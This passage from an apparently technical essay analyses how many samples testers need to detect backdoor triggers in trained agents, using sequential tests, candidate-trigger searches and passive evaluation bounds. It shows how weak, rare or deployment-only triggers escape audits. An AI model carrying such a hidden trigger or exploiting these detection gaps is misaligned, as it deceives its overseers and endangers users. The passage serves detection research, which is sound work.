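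Weak triggers are also easier to detect if the tester can switch off exploration. Exploration gives every action a base rate of at least 1.7%. If a trigger adds one percentage point to an action's rate, D is about 0.002 with exploration on, compared with 0.01 with it off if the clean policy never takes that action. Likewise, halving the steering noise to 0.25 would reduce the fixed test from 271 samples to 68.

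If the policy has no randomness, the agent always takes the same action in the same state, so one visit shows whether the trigger works in that exact state. To learn more, the tester needs to vary the lighting, the angle of approach or the position of the triangle. The randomness then comes from the situations instead of the policy.

### When the effect of the trigger is unknown

So far, the tester has known which way the triangle would turn the robot and by how much. If they know only the direction, they can choose the smallest shift worth detecting and test for that. For normal distributions and many others, Lehmann proves that the sequential test is at least as likely to flag a larger shift as a smaller one. But if the real shift is 0.2, a test designed for 0.1 takes about 49 samples on average, compared with 33 for one designed for 0.2.

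The test performs worse when the true shift is smaller than the chosen one. At a shift of 0.05, halfway between the two hypotheses, the total does not drift up or down on average, so the test takes about 217 samples on average and flags the robot half the time. Wald's equation cannot give this average because it would require dividing zero by zero. Wald's *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* derives closer limits for cases near this point, where his earlier limits were too far apart to be useful. The sequential test can even need more samples than a fixed one here. In Lehmann's example, which tests a probability of 0.4 against 0.6 with 0.5% error rates, the fixed test needs 160 samples, while the sequential test averages 170 when the true probability is 0.5.

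If the direction is unknown as well, the tester can use the generalised likelihood ratio, which compares p0 with whichever shift fits the data best. For n steering commands with average x̄, its logarithm is

n x̄²/(2σ²).

Even a clean robot gets a positive score because its average command is never exactly zero, so the cutoff must be higher. For 5% errors and a real shift of 0.1, the fixed test needs 325 samples instead of 271. An unknown direction requires more samples when the action has many parts. For an ant's eight-number action, detecting a shift of total size 0.1 in an unknown direction would take about 570 samples. If the trigger moved each of the eight numbers by 0.1 in a known direction, D would be eight times larger and the fixed test would need 34 samples.

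For a list of separate actions, statisticians call the corresponding problem identity testing. The tester knows the clean probabilities of k actions and wants to detect any change of at least τ in total variation distance. In the hardest cases, this takes on the order of √k/τ² samples, or 1,000 for 100 actions and τ = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Checking one named action for a shift of τ would take on the order of 1/τ² samples, or 100, while estimating all the probabilities to that accuracy would take k/τ², or 10,000. Testing takes fewer samples than full estimation because the tester only has to decide whether anything changed. When the clean probabilities are equal, for example, the tester can count how often two samples show the same action, since any change in the probabilities makes such matches more frequent.

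### Where the baseline comes from

The tests above also assume that p0 is known. The simplest way to estimate it is to cover the triangle and record the same robot on the same square. This comparison needs no clean robot, but it shows only that the triangle affects the robot's behavior. A clean robot might also react to floor markings for a good reason. Comparison with a separately trained robot that the tester trusts could rule that out, but two clean robots may steer differently for reasons unrelated to the triangle. Shihab and colleagues, who propose keeping policies close to a reference policy, likewise acknowledge that the reference must be trusted.

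Even a perfectly matched baseline contains sampling error. If the tester has m baseline commands and n commands from beside the triangle, 5% error rates require

1/n + 1/m ≤ 1/270.6.

If they record equal numbers of baseline commands and visits to the triangle, they need 542 of each, which is four times as many recordings in total as when p0 is known. With 2,000 baseline commands, 313 visits are enough. With fewer than 271 baseline commands, no number of visits is enough, because the error in the baseline alone is too large.

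More data does not correct a biased baseline. Suppose a slight slope in the floor makes a clean robot steer 0.02 further left beside the triangle than on the square where the tester recorded the baseline. The 271-sample test then has a false-alarm rate of about 16% instead of 5%. If the tester takes 10,000 samples and lowers the cutoff to keep the nominal α at 5%, the test flags about 99% of clean robots.

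The tester can allow for the bias in advance, but must know how large it could be. If the clean mean could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.02 and the triggered mean anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12, the hardest pair to tell apart is 0.02 and 0.08. A test designed for that pair needs 752 samples and also works for every other pair in those ranges. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) studies this approach for general sets of distributions, with the sum of the two error rates limited to 10%, as in the steering example.

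### Learning both distributions from recordings

If neither distribution has a convenient formula, a tester can train a classifier on recordings. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, assume a collection of examples from p0 and from each alternative. For the warehouse robot, these could come from a trusted robot and from robots that the tester has backdoored on purpose. The classifier labels each new sample, and the tester, starting with a stake of 1, bets that the most frequent label so far will appear more often than "clean". The tester flags the robot if the stake reaches 1/α. If the robot is clean and the classifier is adequate, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever flagging it is at most α.

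The classifier need not be very accurate. It only has to give each kind of sample its correct label more often than any other label. Let g be the difference between how often a backdoored robot's samples receive the correct label and how often they receive "clean". The expected number of samples before the alarm is at most of order

ln(1/(αg))/g².

Hsu and Shekhar found that this formula matched the trend in their experiments with artificial data and photographs. They did not test reinforcement-learning policies.

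For a weak trigger, this generality requires many more samples. The best classifier for a single steering command labels it correctly 54% of the time, so g is 0.08. Even if the tester knew the best size of bet in advance, the stake would take about 950 samples on average to reach 20. Wald's test needs about 132 because it uses the exact size of each command and the exact clean probabilities. The betting test also never declares a robot clean. It keeps running if there is no alarm, so a tester who needs a verdict has to set a limit on the number of samples and work out the miss rate at that limit.

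The recordings have to be numerous and representative. Hsu and Shekhar derive a minimum of

ln(1/α)/(KL(p0‖p1) + KL(p1‖p0))

recordings of each kind for classifier-based tests that still work if the two labels are swapped. In the steering example, this is 75, although a useful classifier may need many more. If conditions change after training, the guarantee survives as long as each label's probability changes by less than g/2. That is a margin of only four percentage points here, which a new floor surface might exceed.

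### Correlated samples

A robot that passes the triangle takes several steps near it, and those steps may resemble one another. Suppose each pass provides 50 commands, and any two commands from the same pass have a correlation of 0.1 because of the robot's angle of approach. The variance of their average is then

1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

times what it would be for independent commands. A tester who took 271 commands from five or six passes and treated them as independent would have a false-alarm rate of about 25%. For a true rate of 5%, they would need 32 passes, or 1,600 commands. Longer passes would help little. However many commands a pass contains, it is never worth more than ten independent ones at this correlation, so the tester would need at least 28 passes.

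If the tester knows the clean and triggered action probabilities in every state, this correction is unnecessary. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transitions are the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio of the run is

Σ ln(π₁(aₜ | sₜ)/π₀(aₜ | sₜ)),

where π₀ is the policy with an inert trigger and π₁ the policy with a real one. The states can be strongly correlated without affecting the limits on Wald's error rates, because the test compares each action with what is normal in its own state. The number of samples can still change, since some states may provide more evidence than others. For a recurrent policy, the "state" in this formula has to include everything the network remembers.

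Without those probabilities, the safest choice is to use one sample per episode and reset the robot fully each time. Hsu and Shekhar's test needs the same precaution because it also assumes independent samples. With one-minute episodes, the fixed steering test would take about four and a half hours of robot time, and Wald's test would take about two and a quarter hours on average.

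## Finding one weak trigger among many candidates

A tester who suspects the blue triangle knows where to put the robot, but many testers will have only a list of candidates, such as all the markings on the warehouse floor. Any one of them may be the real trigger, or none. Shihab and colleagues describe this situation with the noisy hidden-trigger model, in which at most one of M candidate triggers is real. Each query tests one candidate and returns one action sampled from the policy when that candidate is present. Inert candidates give samples from p0, and the real trigger gives samples from p1. The tester may choose each query based on all earlier answers, and only has to decide whether the policy is backdoored, without naming the trigger.

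Shihab and colleagues prove that every test of this kind needs at least on the order of M/D samples. Testing a single known candidate takes on the order of 1/D samples, so a tester with a list needs roughly enough samples to test nearly every candidate on it separately.

### Why a clever order of queries does not help

The proof compares a clean policy with a backdoored one whose trigger is equally likely to be any of the M candidates. Let P0 be the distribution of the tester's record of all queries and answers when the policy is clean. Let Pᵢ be the record's distribution when candidate i is the trigger, and let P_mix be the average of the M distributions Pᵢ.

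Take one candidate i and compare P0 with Pᵢ. The probability of a record is a product of the tester's choices and the policy's answers. The tester follows the same rule for choosing queries in both cases, so the choices cancel in the likelihood ratio. The answers from all candidates other than i cancel too. Each query to candidate i then contributes D on average when the policy is clean, which gives

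KL(P0‖Pᵢ) = E₀[Nᵢ] · D.

Here Nᵢ is the number of queries to candidate i, and E₀ is the average over records from a clean policy. This is the chain rule for the KL divergence, and it holds even though the tester decides during testing how often to query i.

The tester does not know which candidate to compare with, so the relevant divergence is the one between P0 and P_mix. KL is convex, which means that the divergence from P0 to an average of distributions is at most the average of the separate divergences. Therefore

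KL(P0‖P_mix) ≤ (D/M) · (E₀[N₁] + … + E₀[N_M]) ≤ nD/M,

where n is the total number of queries. The division by M arises because a query to one candidate provides no evidence about the others.

Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns this into a limit on the total variation distance:

TV ≤ √(nD/(2M)).

Every test obeys α + η ≥ 1 − TV, so a tester who wants the two error rates to add up to at most 1/3 needs a TV of at least 2/3. Squaring both sides gives nD/(2M) ≥ 4/9, or

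n ≥ 8M/(9D).

Shihab and colleagues state their theorem without a constant, but 8/9 follows from the steps of their proof. The miss rate η is an average over the M possible positions of the trigger. Achieving the same miss rate at every position is at least as hard as achieving it on average.

Pinsker's inequality gives a somewhat loose bound when the permitted errors are small. Comparing the verdicts directly gives a tighter one. This works because the divergence between two verdicts can't exceed the divergence between the records behind them. If a test flags 5% of clean policies and 95% of backdoored ones, the divergence between its verdicts is 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65. The average number of samples on a clean policy is then at least 2.65M/D. Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019), in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*, derive the same figure for a test that must be right at least 95% of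 the time. Their intended application was medical diagnosis, where a scanner may need 1 to 10 seconds for each of 10,000 or more points in a tissue image, and one point with a high cancer index is enough for a positive result.

### A shift of two percentage points

In one of Shihab and colleagues' examples, a clean policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the trigger raises the probability of one of them to 1/2 + ρΔ. With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, that probability is 52%. D is then about 0.0008, a twenty-fifth of its value for the bent coin that comes up left 60% of the time. For 64 candidates, three different figures could describe how much testing the search requires.

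| Figure | Formula | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Proved minimum, error rates adding up to 1/3 | 8M/(9D) | about 71,000 |
| The paper's "lower scale" | M/(ρΔ)² | 160,000 |
| The paper's conservative scan | 5M ln M/(ρΔ)² | 3.33 million |

The lower scale is twice M/D, because D is about 2(ρΔ)² for a coin. Its order of magnitude is right, which is enough for the theorem, but 160,000 samples is more than the proof requires. The factor of 5 in the last row comes from the script that computes the budgets, and Shihab and colleagues do not present that row as a lower bound.

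They also leave the meaning of ρ and Δ open. In the definition, these are just two numbers between 0 and 1 whose squared product limits D. Perhaps ρ is the share of visits on which the trigger has an effect, and Δ is the resulting change in the action probability. The trigger in the example would then add 20 percentage points to that probability on one visit in ten.

If that reading is right, it matters whether the tester can tell those visits apart. Suppose the trigger works only in bright light, which the warehouse has a tenth of the time. A tester who ignores the light sees an average shift of two points. On a bright visit D is 0.087, so a tester who records the light gets an average of 0.0087 per visit, 11 times as much evidence as one who ignores it. Making every visit bright, if the tester can control the light, would give 109 times as much evidence as ignoring it.

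### Whether a search costs an extra factor of ln M

The conservative scan takes 47 times as many samples as the proved minimum, partly because of the factor ln M, which is 4.2 for 64 candidates. Shihab and colleagues include this factor to allow for multiple testing. If a tester ran 64 separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one would give a false alarm on 96% of clean policies. To keep α at 5% for the whole list, each test needs a rate of about 0.05/64, or 0.08%.

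Testing every candidate with the same fixed number of samples requires a lot of sampling. For a miss rate of 5%, the fixed test needs about 14,400 samples per candidate, compared with 6,800 when there is only one candidate, and about 920,000 in total. Most of these samples are used to collect enough data to confirm a trigger in candidates that seemed harmless early on.

Wald's sequential test, run on one candidate at a time, avoids most of that waste. The boundaries for the running total become:

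- above ln((1 − η)M/α), flag the policy and end the scan;
- below about ln η, drop the candidate and start on the next.

Only the upper boundary depends on M. The lower one controls misses, and since there is at most one real trigger, a 5% chance of dropping it is a 5% miss rate for the entire scan. It can therefore stay at ln 0.05, or about −3, however long the list is. A clean candidate nearly always leaves through this boundary. Its total falls by D per sample on average, so by Wald's equation it takes about 3/D samples to clear. The whole scan averages about

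3M/D

samples on a clean policy, or 240,000 in the example. The table gives the cost per clean candidate as a multiple of 1/D, with α and η at 5% for the list as a whole.

| Candidates | Fixed test | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.41 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 11.56 | 2.99 |
| 1,024 | 15.35 | 3.00 |
| 1 million | 24.30 | 3.00 |

In units of 1/D, the test length per candidate keeps rising with ln M for the fixed test but levels off at ln 20 for the sequential test. No test with these error rates can average less than 2.65M/D on a clean policy, so the sequential scan is within about 13% of the best possible. The ln M factor in the conservative scan therefore comes from that detector, and a tester who can stop early can avoid it.

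The logarithm still adds some samples. On a backdoored policy, the scan clears about half of the inert candidates, on average, before it reaches the trigger. It then has to raise the trigger's total to 7.1, whereas 2.9 would be enough for a single suspect. This takes about 5,000 extra samples, but only once, in a scan that averages about 130,000 samples overall.

The lower scale of 160,000 samples is also not a true minimum, because a more lenient scan can use fewer. With a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, which add up to just under 1/3, the lower boundary is at ln 0.3, or about −1.2, and the scan averages about 96,000 samples on a clean policy.

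These averages are fairly dependable because a scan adds up many separate tests. The number of samples for one clean candidate has a standard deviation of about 80% of its mean, but for 64 candidates together the figure is about 10%. Stopping every scan at 300,000 samples would cut short only about one clean scan in 100.

Even so, 240,000 samples is a lot for a physical robot. If each sample takes a one-minute episode, the scan would take 167 days of continuous running. In a simulator running a thousand episodes at once, it would take four hours.

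### Biased coins, radio channels and genes

Statisticians and engineers have studied nearly the same search for other purposes. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, consider an unlimited supply of coins, a small fraction f of which favour heads while the rest favour tails. The player wants to find a coin that almost certainly favours heads, using as few tosses as possible. The best strategy is always to toss the coin with the highest likelihood ratio so far in favour of heads bias. They prove this by treating each coin's evidence as a token that moves randomly along a line, where the player tries to get any one token past the finish in the fewest moves.

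The closest match to M/D is in Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*. One of their motivating problems is a radio that has to find a vacant channel among many busy ones. They prove that when vacant channels are rare, any reliable search needs about

(1/f) × max(1, 1/D)

samples on average, and that a series of Wald tests comes within a constant factor of this. If f is 1/M and D is below 1, the formula gives M/D.

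Their results also show that finding something rare is much easier than certifying that it is absent. Suppose coins come up heads either 49% or 51% of the time, so that D is again about 0.0008, and one coin in 64 is of the rarer kind. By Malloy and colleagues' formulas, the player needs about 82,000 flips to find such a coin and 9,000 to confirm it. The total, about 91,000, is well under half of the 240,000 samples needed to rule out all 64 candidates.

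The player saves flips by dropping a coin as soon as its tails outnumber its heads, which often happens on the first flip. This discards about 96% of the coins they are looking for, but the supply is unlimited, so they will soon find another. The player goes through about 1,600 coins, at around 50 flips each. A tester looking for a single trigger in a finite list can't use this method, because they would miss the trigger about 96% of the time.

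Fixed tests also do badly in the coin problem. Malloy and colleagues show that a player who flips every coin equally often needs more flips by a factor of order ln(1/f). Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016) prove in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* that this logarithm remains even with the best choice of how often to flip each coin. A poor choice can require many more flips. For coins with probabilities of 50% and 52%, if the player flips each coin no more than about 300 times, the total number of flips grows with the square of 1/f, so making the rare coins half as common quadruples the total instead of doubling it.

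In *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery*, Malloy and Nowak (2012) require the tester to identify all s real signals among n candidates, not just detect whether any exist. A fixed test needs at least on the order of ln n samples per candidate, whereas sequential tests need on the order of ln s. In one of their examples, biologists search 13,071 genes for about 100 involved in the replication of a virus, so ln n is 9.5 and ln s is 4.6. For a single hidden trigger, s is 1 and ln s is 0, so the number of samples needed per candidate is a constant that depends on the permitted error. This agrees with the levelling-off in the table above.

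### Searching without knowing the strength of the trigger

A Wald scan needs both p0 and p1, but a tester seldom knows how strongly a hidden trigger would act. Malloy and Nowak propose a simpler method, sequential thresholding, which needs only p0 and the direction of the shift. The tester samples every candidate the same number of times, drops those that fall below the clean median, and repeats the process with fresh samples of the survivors. Each round removes about half of the inert candidates, so later rounds need fewer samples, while a real trigger should survive every round. Astronomers looking for signals from other civilisations similarly test a frequency up to five times and move on after the first weak reading.

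With 64 candidates and a two-point shift, 11 rounds reduce the false-alarm rate to about 3%. Keeping the overall miss rate at 5% takes about 4,200 samples per candidate in each round. The total on a clean policy is about 540,000 samples, because the later rounds together use only as many as the first. This is more than twice as many as the Wald scan needs but well below the fixed scan's 920,000. As with a single suspect, the tester still has to choose the smallest shift worth finding, which here determines the length of a round.

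Not knowing p0 can require many more samples. Jamieson and colleagues consider a tester who takes one normally distributed sample from each candidate to find out whether a small share f of the candidates have a different mean. If the tester does not know the two means or the share, the number of samples required for a weak signal grows with the square of σ²/(fΔ²), where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the difference in means. If the tester knows all three, the number grows with σ²/(f²Δ²). For the steering robot, with σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, not knowing the means and the share multiplies the number of samples required by about 25, ignoring constant factors.

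The tester in the hidden-trigger model is better off, since they can return to the same candidate many times. If all inert candidates share one p0, they can also serve as controls for each other. With 64 candidates and at most one trigger, using the other 63 as a baseline adds less than 2% to the number of samples needed for each comparison. Real floor markings may not share one p0. For example, a robot may turn left more often beside a marking near a corner simply because the route goes left there. Each marking then needs its own baseline, which the tester can get by covering it up, but this takes several times as many samples.

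### Clearing a list and catching a trigger

The candidates may also differ in how much evidence they give. Replacing D by a separate Dᵢ for each candidate turns the cost of a clean scan from 3M/D into

3 × (1/D₁ + 1/D₂ + … + 1/D_M).

The weakest candidates account for most of this sum. If 63 candidates have a D of 0.5 and one has a D of 0.0008, the 63 need a few hundred samples in total and the other one needs almost 4,000. A tester with few samples available might reasonably leave that candidate out and report the omission.

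*Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) derives the same sum for clean lists. It also shows that the ideal is to spread samples over all candidates in proportion to 1/Dᵢ when the list is clean, but to give nearly all of them to the anomaly when there is one. The paper's method, Murphy Sampling, achieves both without the tester having to know in advance which kind of list it is. At each step, the method assumes that an anomaly exists and queries each candidate with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence so far, that it is the worst one. The queries therefore converge on a real trigger if there is one. Otherwise, each candidate that starts to look innocent makes the others relatively more suspicious, so the queries spread out.

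Finding the trigger takes on the order of M/D samples, and confirming it takes about ln(1/δ)/D for an error rate δ. This theory's estimate of order 1/D, with no factor of M, applies only in the limit of extremely small error rates, where confirmation takes far longer than the search. With 64 candidates, confirmation wouldn't take longer than the search until the error rate fell to around e⁻⁶⁴, which is far lower than any tester would need. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves prove that even an optimal test has to sample every candidate.

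Adaptive choice can still help by a constant factor. Tabata and colleagues simulated a rule that favours candidates whose results already look bad, and testing always ended sooner with it than with two standard bandit rules. Their method also sets a stricter standard for flagging than for clearing, for the same reason that the upper boundary of the Wald scan depends on M and the lower one does not.

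### Triggers imposed on trained agents

Shihab and colleagues also applied their formula to two kinds of trained agent. One was the maze-running ant from the AntMaze task, which the steering example is based on. They trained agents with five random seeds for a million steps each and recorded 100 runs per seed. They then clustered the states the ants had visited at bottlenecks to find plausible places for a trigger, and measured the action noise there.

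None of the ants had learned a backdoor. Shihab and colleagues imposed shifts of 0.1 and 0.5 and calculated the sample budget for each from the measured noise. They also assumed ten candidates for each path through the maze. The table adds the average for a sequential scan with 5% error rates.

| Candidates | Shift | D | M/D | Sequential scan, 3M/D | Paper's scan, 5M ln M/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
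| 20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 14,979 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 120 | 600 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 87,641 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 160 | 480 | 3,506 |
| 160 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 203,007 |
| 160 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 320 | 960 | 8,121 |

A shift five times as large reduces every budget by a factor of 25. The number of candidates matters less, since the sequential scan takes eight times as long with eight times as many candidates. The approximation 3M/D leaves out the last sample's overshoot past the boundary, which adds about 3% at a shift of 0.1 and nearly 25% at 0.5, where each sample is a large step.

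Shihab and colleagues report checking the budgets with 1,000 simulated detector trials per setting, but their tables contain only the calculated budgets. They describe these experiments as a way of translating measured quantities into the theorem, and do not claim to have shown that such environments are hard to audit. The figures show how long a search would take if a trigger of the given strength existed. They don't establish whether attackers would build triggers this weak, and most published backdoors are far stronger.

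### Every candidate needs a visit

The other agents were trained on a small version of Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The candidates were distinct screens from 200 recorded games, and the trigger was the imposed swap of the agent's preferred action with one other, for which D is 3.61. For 100 screens, M/D is 27.7, which the paper rounds up to a lower scale of 28 samples.

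A tester who took 28 samples would leave at least 72 of the 100 screens unvisited. If the trigger were on one of those, nothing in the record would reveal it, however strong it was. This gives a different lower bound, which does not involve D. Until the tester queries the real trigger, their record has the same distribution as it would for a clean policy. With n queries they can reach at most n candidates, so a trigger in a random position has at most an n/M chance of being among them. Hence TV ≤ n/M, and

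α + η ≥ 1 − n/M.

For the two error rates to add up to at most 1/3, the tester needs n ≥ 2M/3 queries, or 67 for 100 screens. For both error rates to be 5%, the tester needs 90 queries.

Shihab and colleagues' theorem still holds here, but with the constant 8/9 it gives a lower bound of only 25 samples, which is uninformative. The coverage bound is larger whenever D exceeds 4/3. For a trigger that forces an action, D is infinite and M/D is zero, even though the tester must still take samples. Malloy and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because the maximum of 1 and 1/D never falls below one sample per candidate.

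For these screens, a sequential scan needs only slightly more queries than testing each screen once. If the agent takes its preferred action on the first query of a clean screen, the tester clears the screen. Otherwise, the tester samples it again. Clean screens take 1.11 queries on average.

| Candidate screens | M/D | Coverage bound, 2M/3 | Sequential scan, average | Paper's scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
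| 100 | 28 | 67 | 111 | 639 |
| 1,000 | 278 | 667 | 1,111 | 9,577 |
| 10,000 | 2,773 | 6,667 | 11,111 | 127,688 |

With 100 screens, the tester flags the policy if the swapped action leads the preferred one by two on any screen. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 3% for the whole list and a miss rate of about 2%. Longer lists need a lead of three or four, but this hardly changes the average because few clean screens reach a lead that large.

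For strong triggers, then, the number of queries needed depends almost entirely on the number of candidates, and a tester gains more from ruling out candidates in advance than from better statistics. The coverage bound assumes that each query tests one candidate, as in the hidden-trigger model. It would not apply if a tester could show the robot several floor markings at once and learn something about all of them from a single action.

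## Waiting for a rare trigger to appear

Testing candidate triggers one by one requires a list of them and a way to present each one to the robot. Many owners have neither, so they run the robot in a warehouse and watch for faulty behavior. How well this passive testing works depends mainly on the trigger frequency ε, the probability that an ordinary test situation contains the trigger.

### Behaviour that stands out

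Suppose the blue triangle makes the robot drive into a shelf, which a clean robot never does. Each test is one trip, and a trip contains no triangle with probability 1 − ε. If the trips are independent, the chance that all m of them miss the trigger is

(1 − ε)^m.

A tester who wants a miss rate of at most η therefore needs

m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.001 and η = 5%, the tester needs 2,995 trips. The first triangle appears after 1/ε = 1,000 trips on average, but a tester who stops at 1,000 has a 37% chance of having seen none.

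Because −ln(1 − ε) is larger than ε, ln(1/η)/ε tests are always enough. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this simpler formula and gets 2,996 tests for 95% detection and 4,606 for 99%. The theorem states that this many tests are required, but its proof shows only that they are enough. For rare triggers, the two formulas differ by a few tests at most. For a trigger present in half of all situations, the simpler one gives six tests for 95% detection, although five are enough.

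At one minute per trip, 3,000 trips take 50 hours. For a trigger that appears once in a million trips, the tester would need nearly six years. If the triangle causes a crash only half the time it appears, it causes crashes in only ε/2 of trips, so the tester needs twice as many trips.

Independence between trips matters more than these refinements. If ε is 0.001 because one warehouse in a thousand has blue triangles on its floor, a tester who makes all 3,000 trips in one warehouse has a 0.1% chance of encountering the trigger, rather than the 95% chance that 3,000 independent trips would give.

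### The rule of three

After m trips without a crash, the tester can turn the formula round. If the crash rate were high enough to make (1 − ε)^m less than 5%, a clean record would have been unlikely. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m,

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trips, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the robot crashes on fewer than one trip in 1,000.

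The claim covers only visible misbehaviour under the test conditions, and a low rate of misbehaviour can still cause a lot of damage. A fleet of 100 such robots making one-minute trips round the clock completes 144,000 trips a day, so a crash rate just below the limit would mean over 140 crashes a day.

The probability that the robot is clean depends on how common backdoors are and how rare their triggers are, so the 95% confidence level does not measure it. If one robot in ten has a backdoor whose trigger appears on one trip in a thousand (ε = 0.001), then 3,000 clean trips lower the chance that this robot has one from 10% to about 0.55%. If the trigger appears on only one trip in a million, the same 3,000 trips lower it to 9.97%.

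### Rare triggers with ordinary-looking effects

Real agents also fail for ordinary reasons, as Vyas and colleagues' LavaWorld agents did in about 5% of trigger-free episodes. If the lava cross appeared naturally on one map in 1,000 and always caused a failure, it would raise the failure rate from 5% to 5.095%. In 3,000 episodes, the tester would see about 150 ordinary failures and three caused by the trigger. Detecting the increase from the failure rate alone would take about 575,000 episodes, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%.

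The same problem arises when the triggered action is one that a clean policy often takes. Suppose the tester writes down each action but not what the robot could see at the time. A clean policy gives samples from p0. A backdoored policy gives samples from a mixture,

(1 − ε)p0 + εp1,

since only a fraction ε of the situations contain the trigger. The per-sample signal is then

D = −Σ p0(a) ln(1 + ε(p1(a)/p0(a) − 1)),

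where the sum runs over the actions. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. The part of the sum proportional to ε cancels, because the probabilities in p0 and in p1 both add up to 1. What remains is

D ≈ (ε²/2) Σ (p1(a) − p0(a))²/p0(a).

The number of samples grows with 1/D, and therefore with 1/ε², so a trigger that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many samples. The approximation assumes that a clean policy takes every action much more often than the trigger appears. If p1 includes an action that p0 does not, the sum is infinite and the number of samples grows with 1/ε, as it did for the crashing robot. The signal in Shihab and colleagues' hidden-trigger model, ρ²Δ², has the same form if ρ is a frequency.

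For example, suppose a clean robot turns left half the time, and a backdoored one does the same except that it always turns left when it sees the triangle. With ε = 0.001, the overall share of left turns rises from 50% to 50.05%. The sum in the formula equals 1, so D is 0.0000005, and the fixed test with 5% error rates needs about 10.8 million samples. At one sample per one-minute trip, collecting them would take more than 20 years. Wald's sequential test would roughly halve that time.

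The tester would also need to know the clean share of left turns with an error well below 0.05 percentage points. A pallet left in one aisle for a week could shift that share by more than 0.05 points.

### Recording the situation

The trigger in this example looks weak only because the tester has pooled the few left turns beside the triangle with many others. As with the trigger that worked only in bright light, a tester who records which turns were beside the triangle can measure the trigger's full effect on those visits. The average evidence per trip is then ε times the evidence from one visit, so the number of trips needed grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

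Five visits to the triangle are enough here, because a clean robot turns left on all five about 3% of the time and a backdoored one always does. To have a 95% chance of at least five visits, the tester needs about 9,150 trips, less than a thousandth of the 10.8 million.

| Trigger frequency ε | Crash that a clean robot never has | Left turns, actions only | Left turns, triangle recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
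| 0.01 | 299 | 108,000 | 913 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 10.8 million | 9,150 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 1.08 billion | 91,500 |

The last column assumes that the tester knows to look at the triangle. Otherwise, the tester again has to search a list of candidates, which includes everything in the recordings. With 64 floor markings, each present on one trip in 1,000, the tester has to require left turns on 11 out of 11 trips with a given marking to keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. This takes about 17,000 trips in total. With a million candidates, the tester has to require 25 out of 25, which takes about 34,000 trips.

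These numbers rise slowly because several markings can appear on the same trip in the example, so the tester can use the same recordings for all of them. If each trip instead shows exactly one of M equally frequent markings, ε is 1/M and the number of trips needed grows at least in proportion to M, much as the M/D bound requires when the tester chooses the queries.

Some triggers combine several conditions, which makes them rarer still. Sixty-four markings form 2,016 pairs. If each marking appears on one trip in 100, independently of the others, a given pair appears on one trip in 10,000. Checking all the pairs would take about 230,000 trips.

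Recordings also limit which screens can become candidates. Shihab and colleagues recorded 200 games of Breakout. A screen that arises in one game in 1,000 has an 82% chance of being absent from all 200, so a tester who built a list of candidates from such recordings would probably never test it.

### When deployment differs from the test

So far ε has been the trigger's frequency in both testing and deployment, but the two frequencies can differ greatly. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow. A customer in a snowy region will drive in snow on almost every trip. Let δ be the trigger's frequency in deployment. An attacker who planted the trigger may be able to choose δ by putting the triangle on the buyer's floor.

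Srivastava asks how accurately a passive tester can estimate the deployment risk, which is the average loss per situation on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the difference in average loss between situations with and without the trigger. The proof compares a safe policy with an unsafe one that acts differently only when the trigger is present.

- Send both policies through the same m test situations. Their records can differ only if at least one situation contains the trigger, so the total variation distance between the records is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^m.
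- In deployment, the risks of the two policies differ by at least δL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between them is off by at least δL/2.
- Deciding which side to be on is a test between the two policies. Since α + η ≥ 1 − TV, the estimate is on the wrong side with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^m/2, averaged over the two.

Multiplying the last two results shows that, for at least one of the policies, the expected error of any estimate is at least

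(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the triangle appears on one test trip in 1,000 but on half the trips in the buyer's warehouse, and L is 1. After 100 test trips, the expected error is at least 0.11, compared with a difference of 0.5 between the true risks. After 3,000 trips, the bound falls to 0.006. The bound falls because mε, the expected number of triggers in the test, rises from 0.1 to 3. As long as mε is at most 1/6, the bound stays above 5δL/24.

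The theorem's constant is a little loose. With no tests, the best estimate is the midpoint between the two possible risks, which is off by δL/2 when they differ by exactly δL, but the theorem's lower bound on the error is only δL/4. This doesn't affect the theorem's main consequence, that how often the trigger appears in testing determines how fast the tester learns, and how often it appears in deployment determines how much an error matters.

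A tester can apply the rule of three to deployment only with some knowledge of how deployment differs from the test. If no kind of situation is more than r times as common in deployment as in the test, then m trips without a crash give an upper bound of 3r/m on the deployment crash rate. For r = 10 and 3,000 trips, the bound is 1%. If an attacker can paint triangles anywhere, the tester can't justify any value of r.

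### Choosing situations without a clue

Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, a tester who actively looks for unusual situations is no better at finding the trigger than one who waits for them. The proof uses a hash function to spread the trigger at random over the possible inputs. The function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and inputs with a number below ε activate the hidden behaviour.

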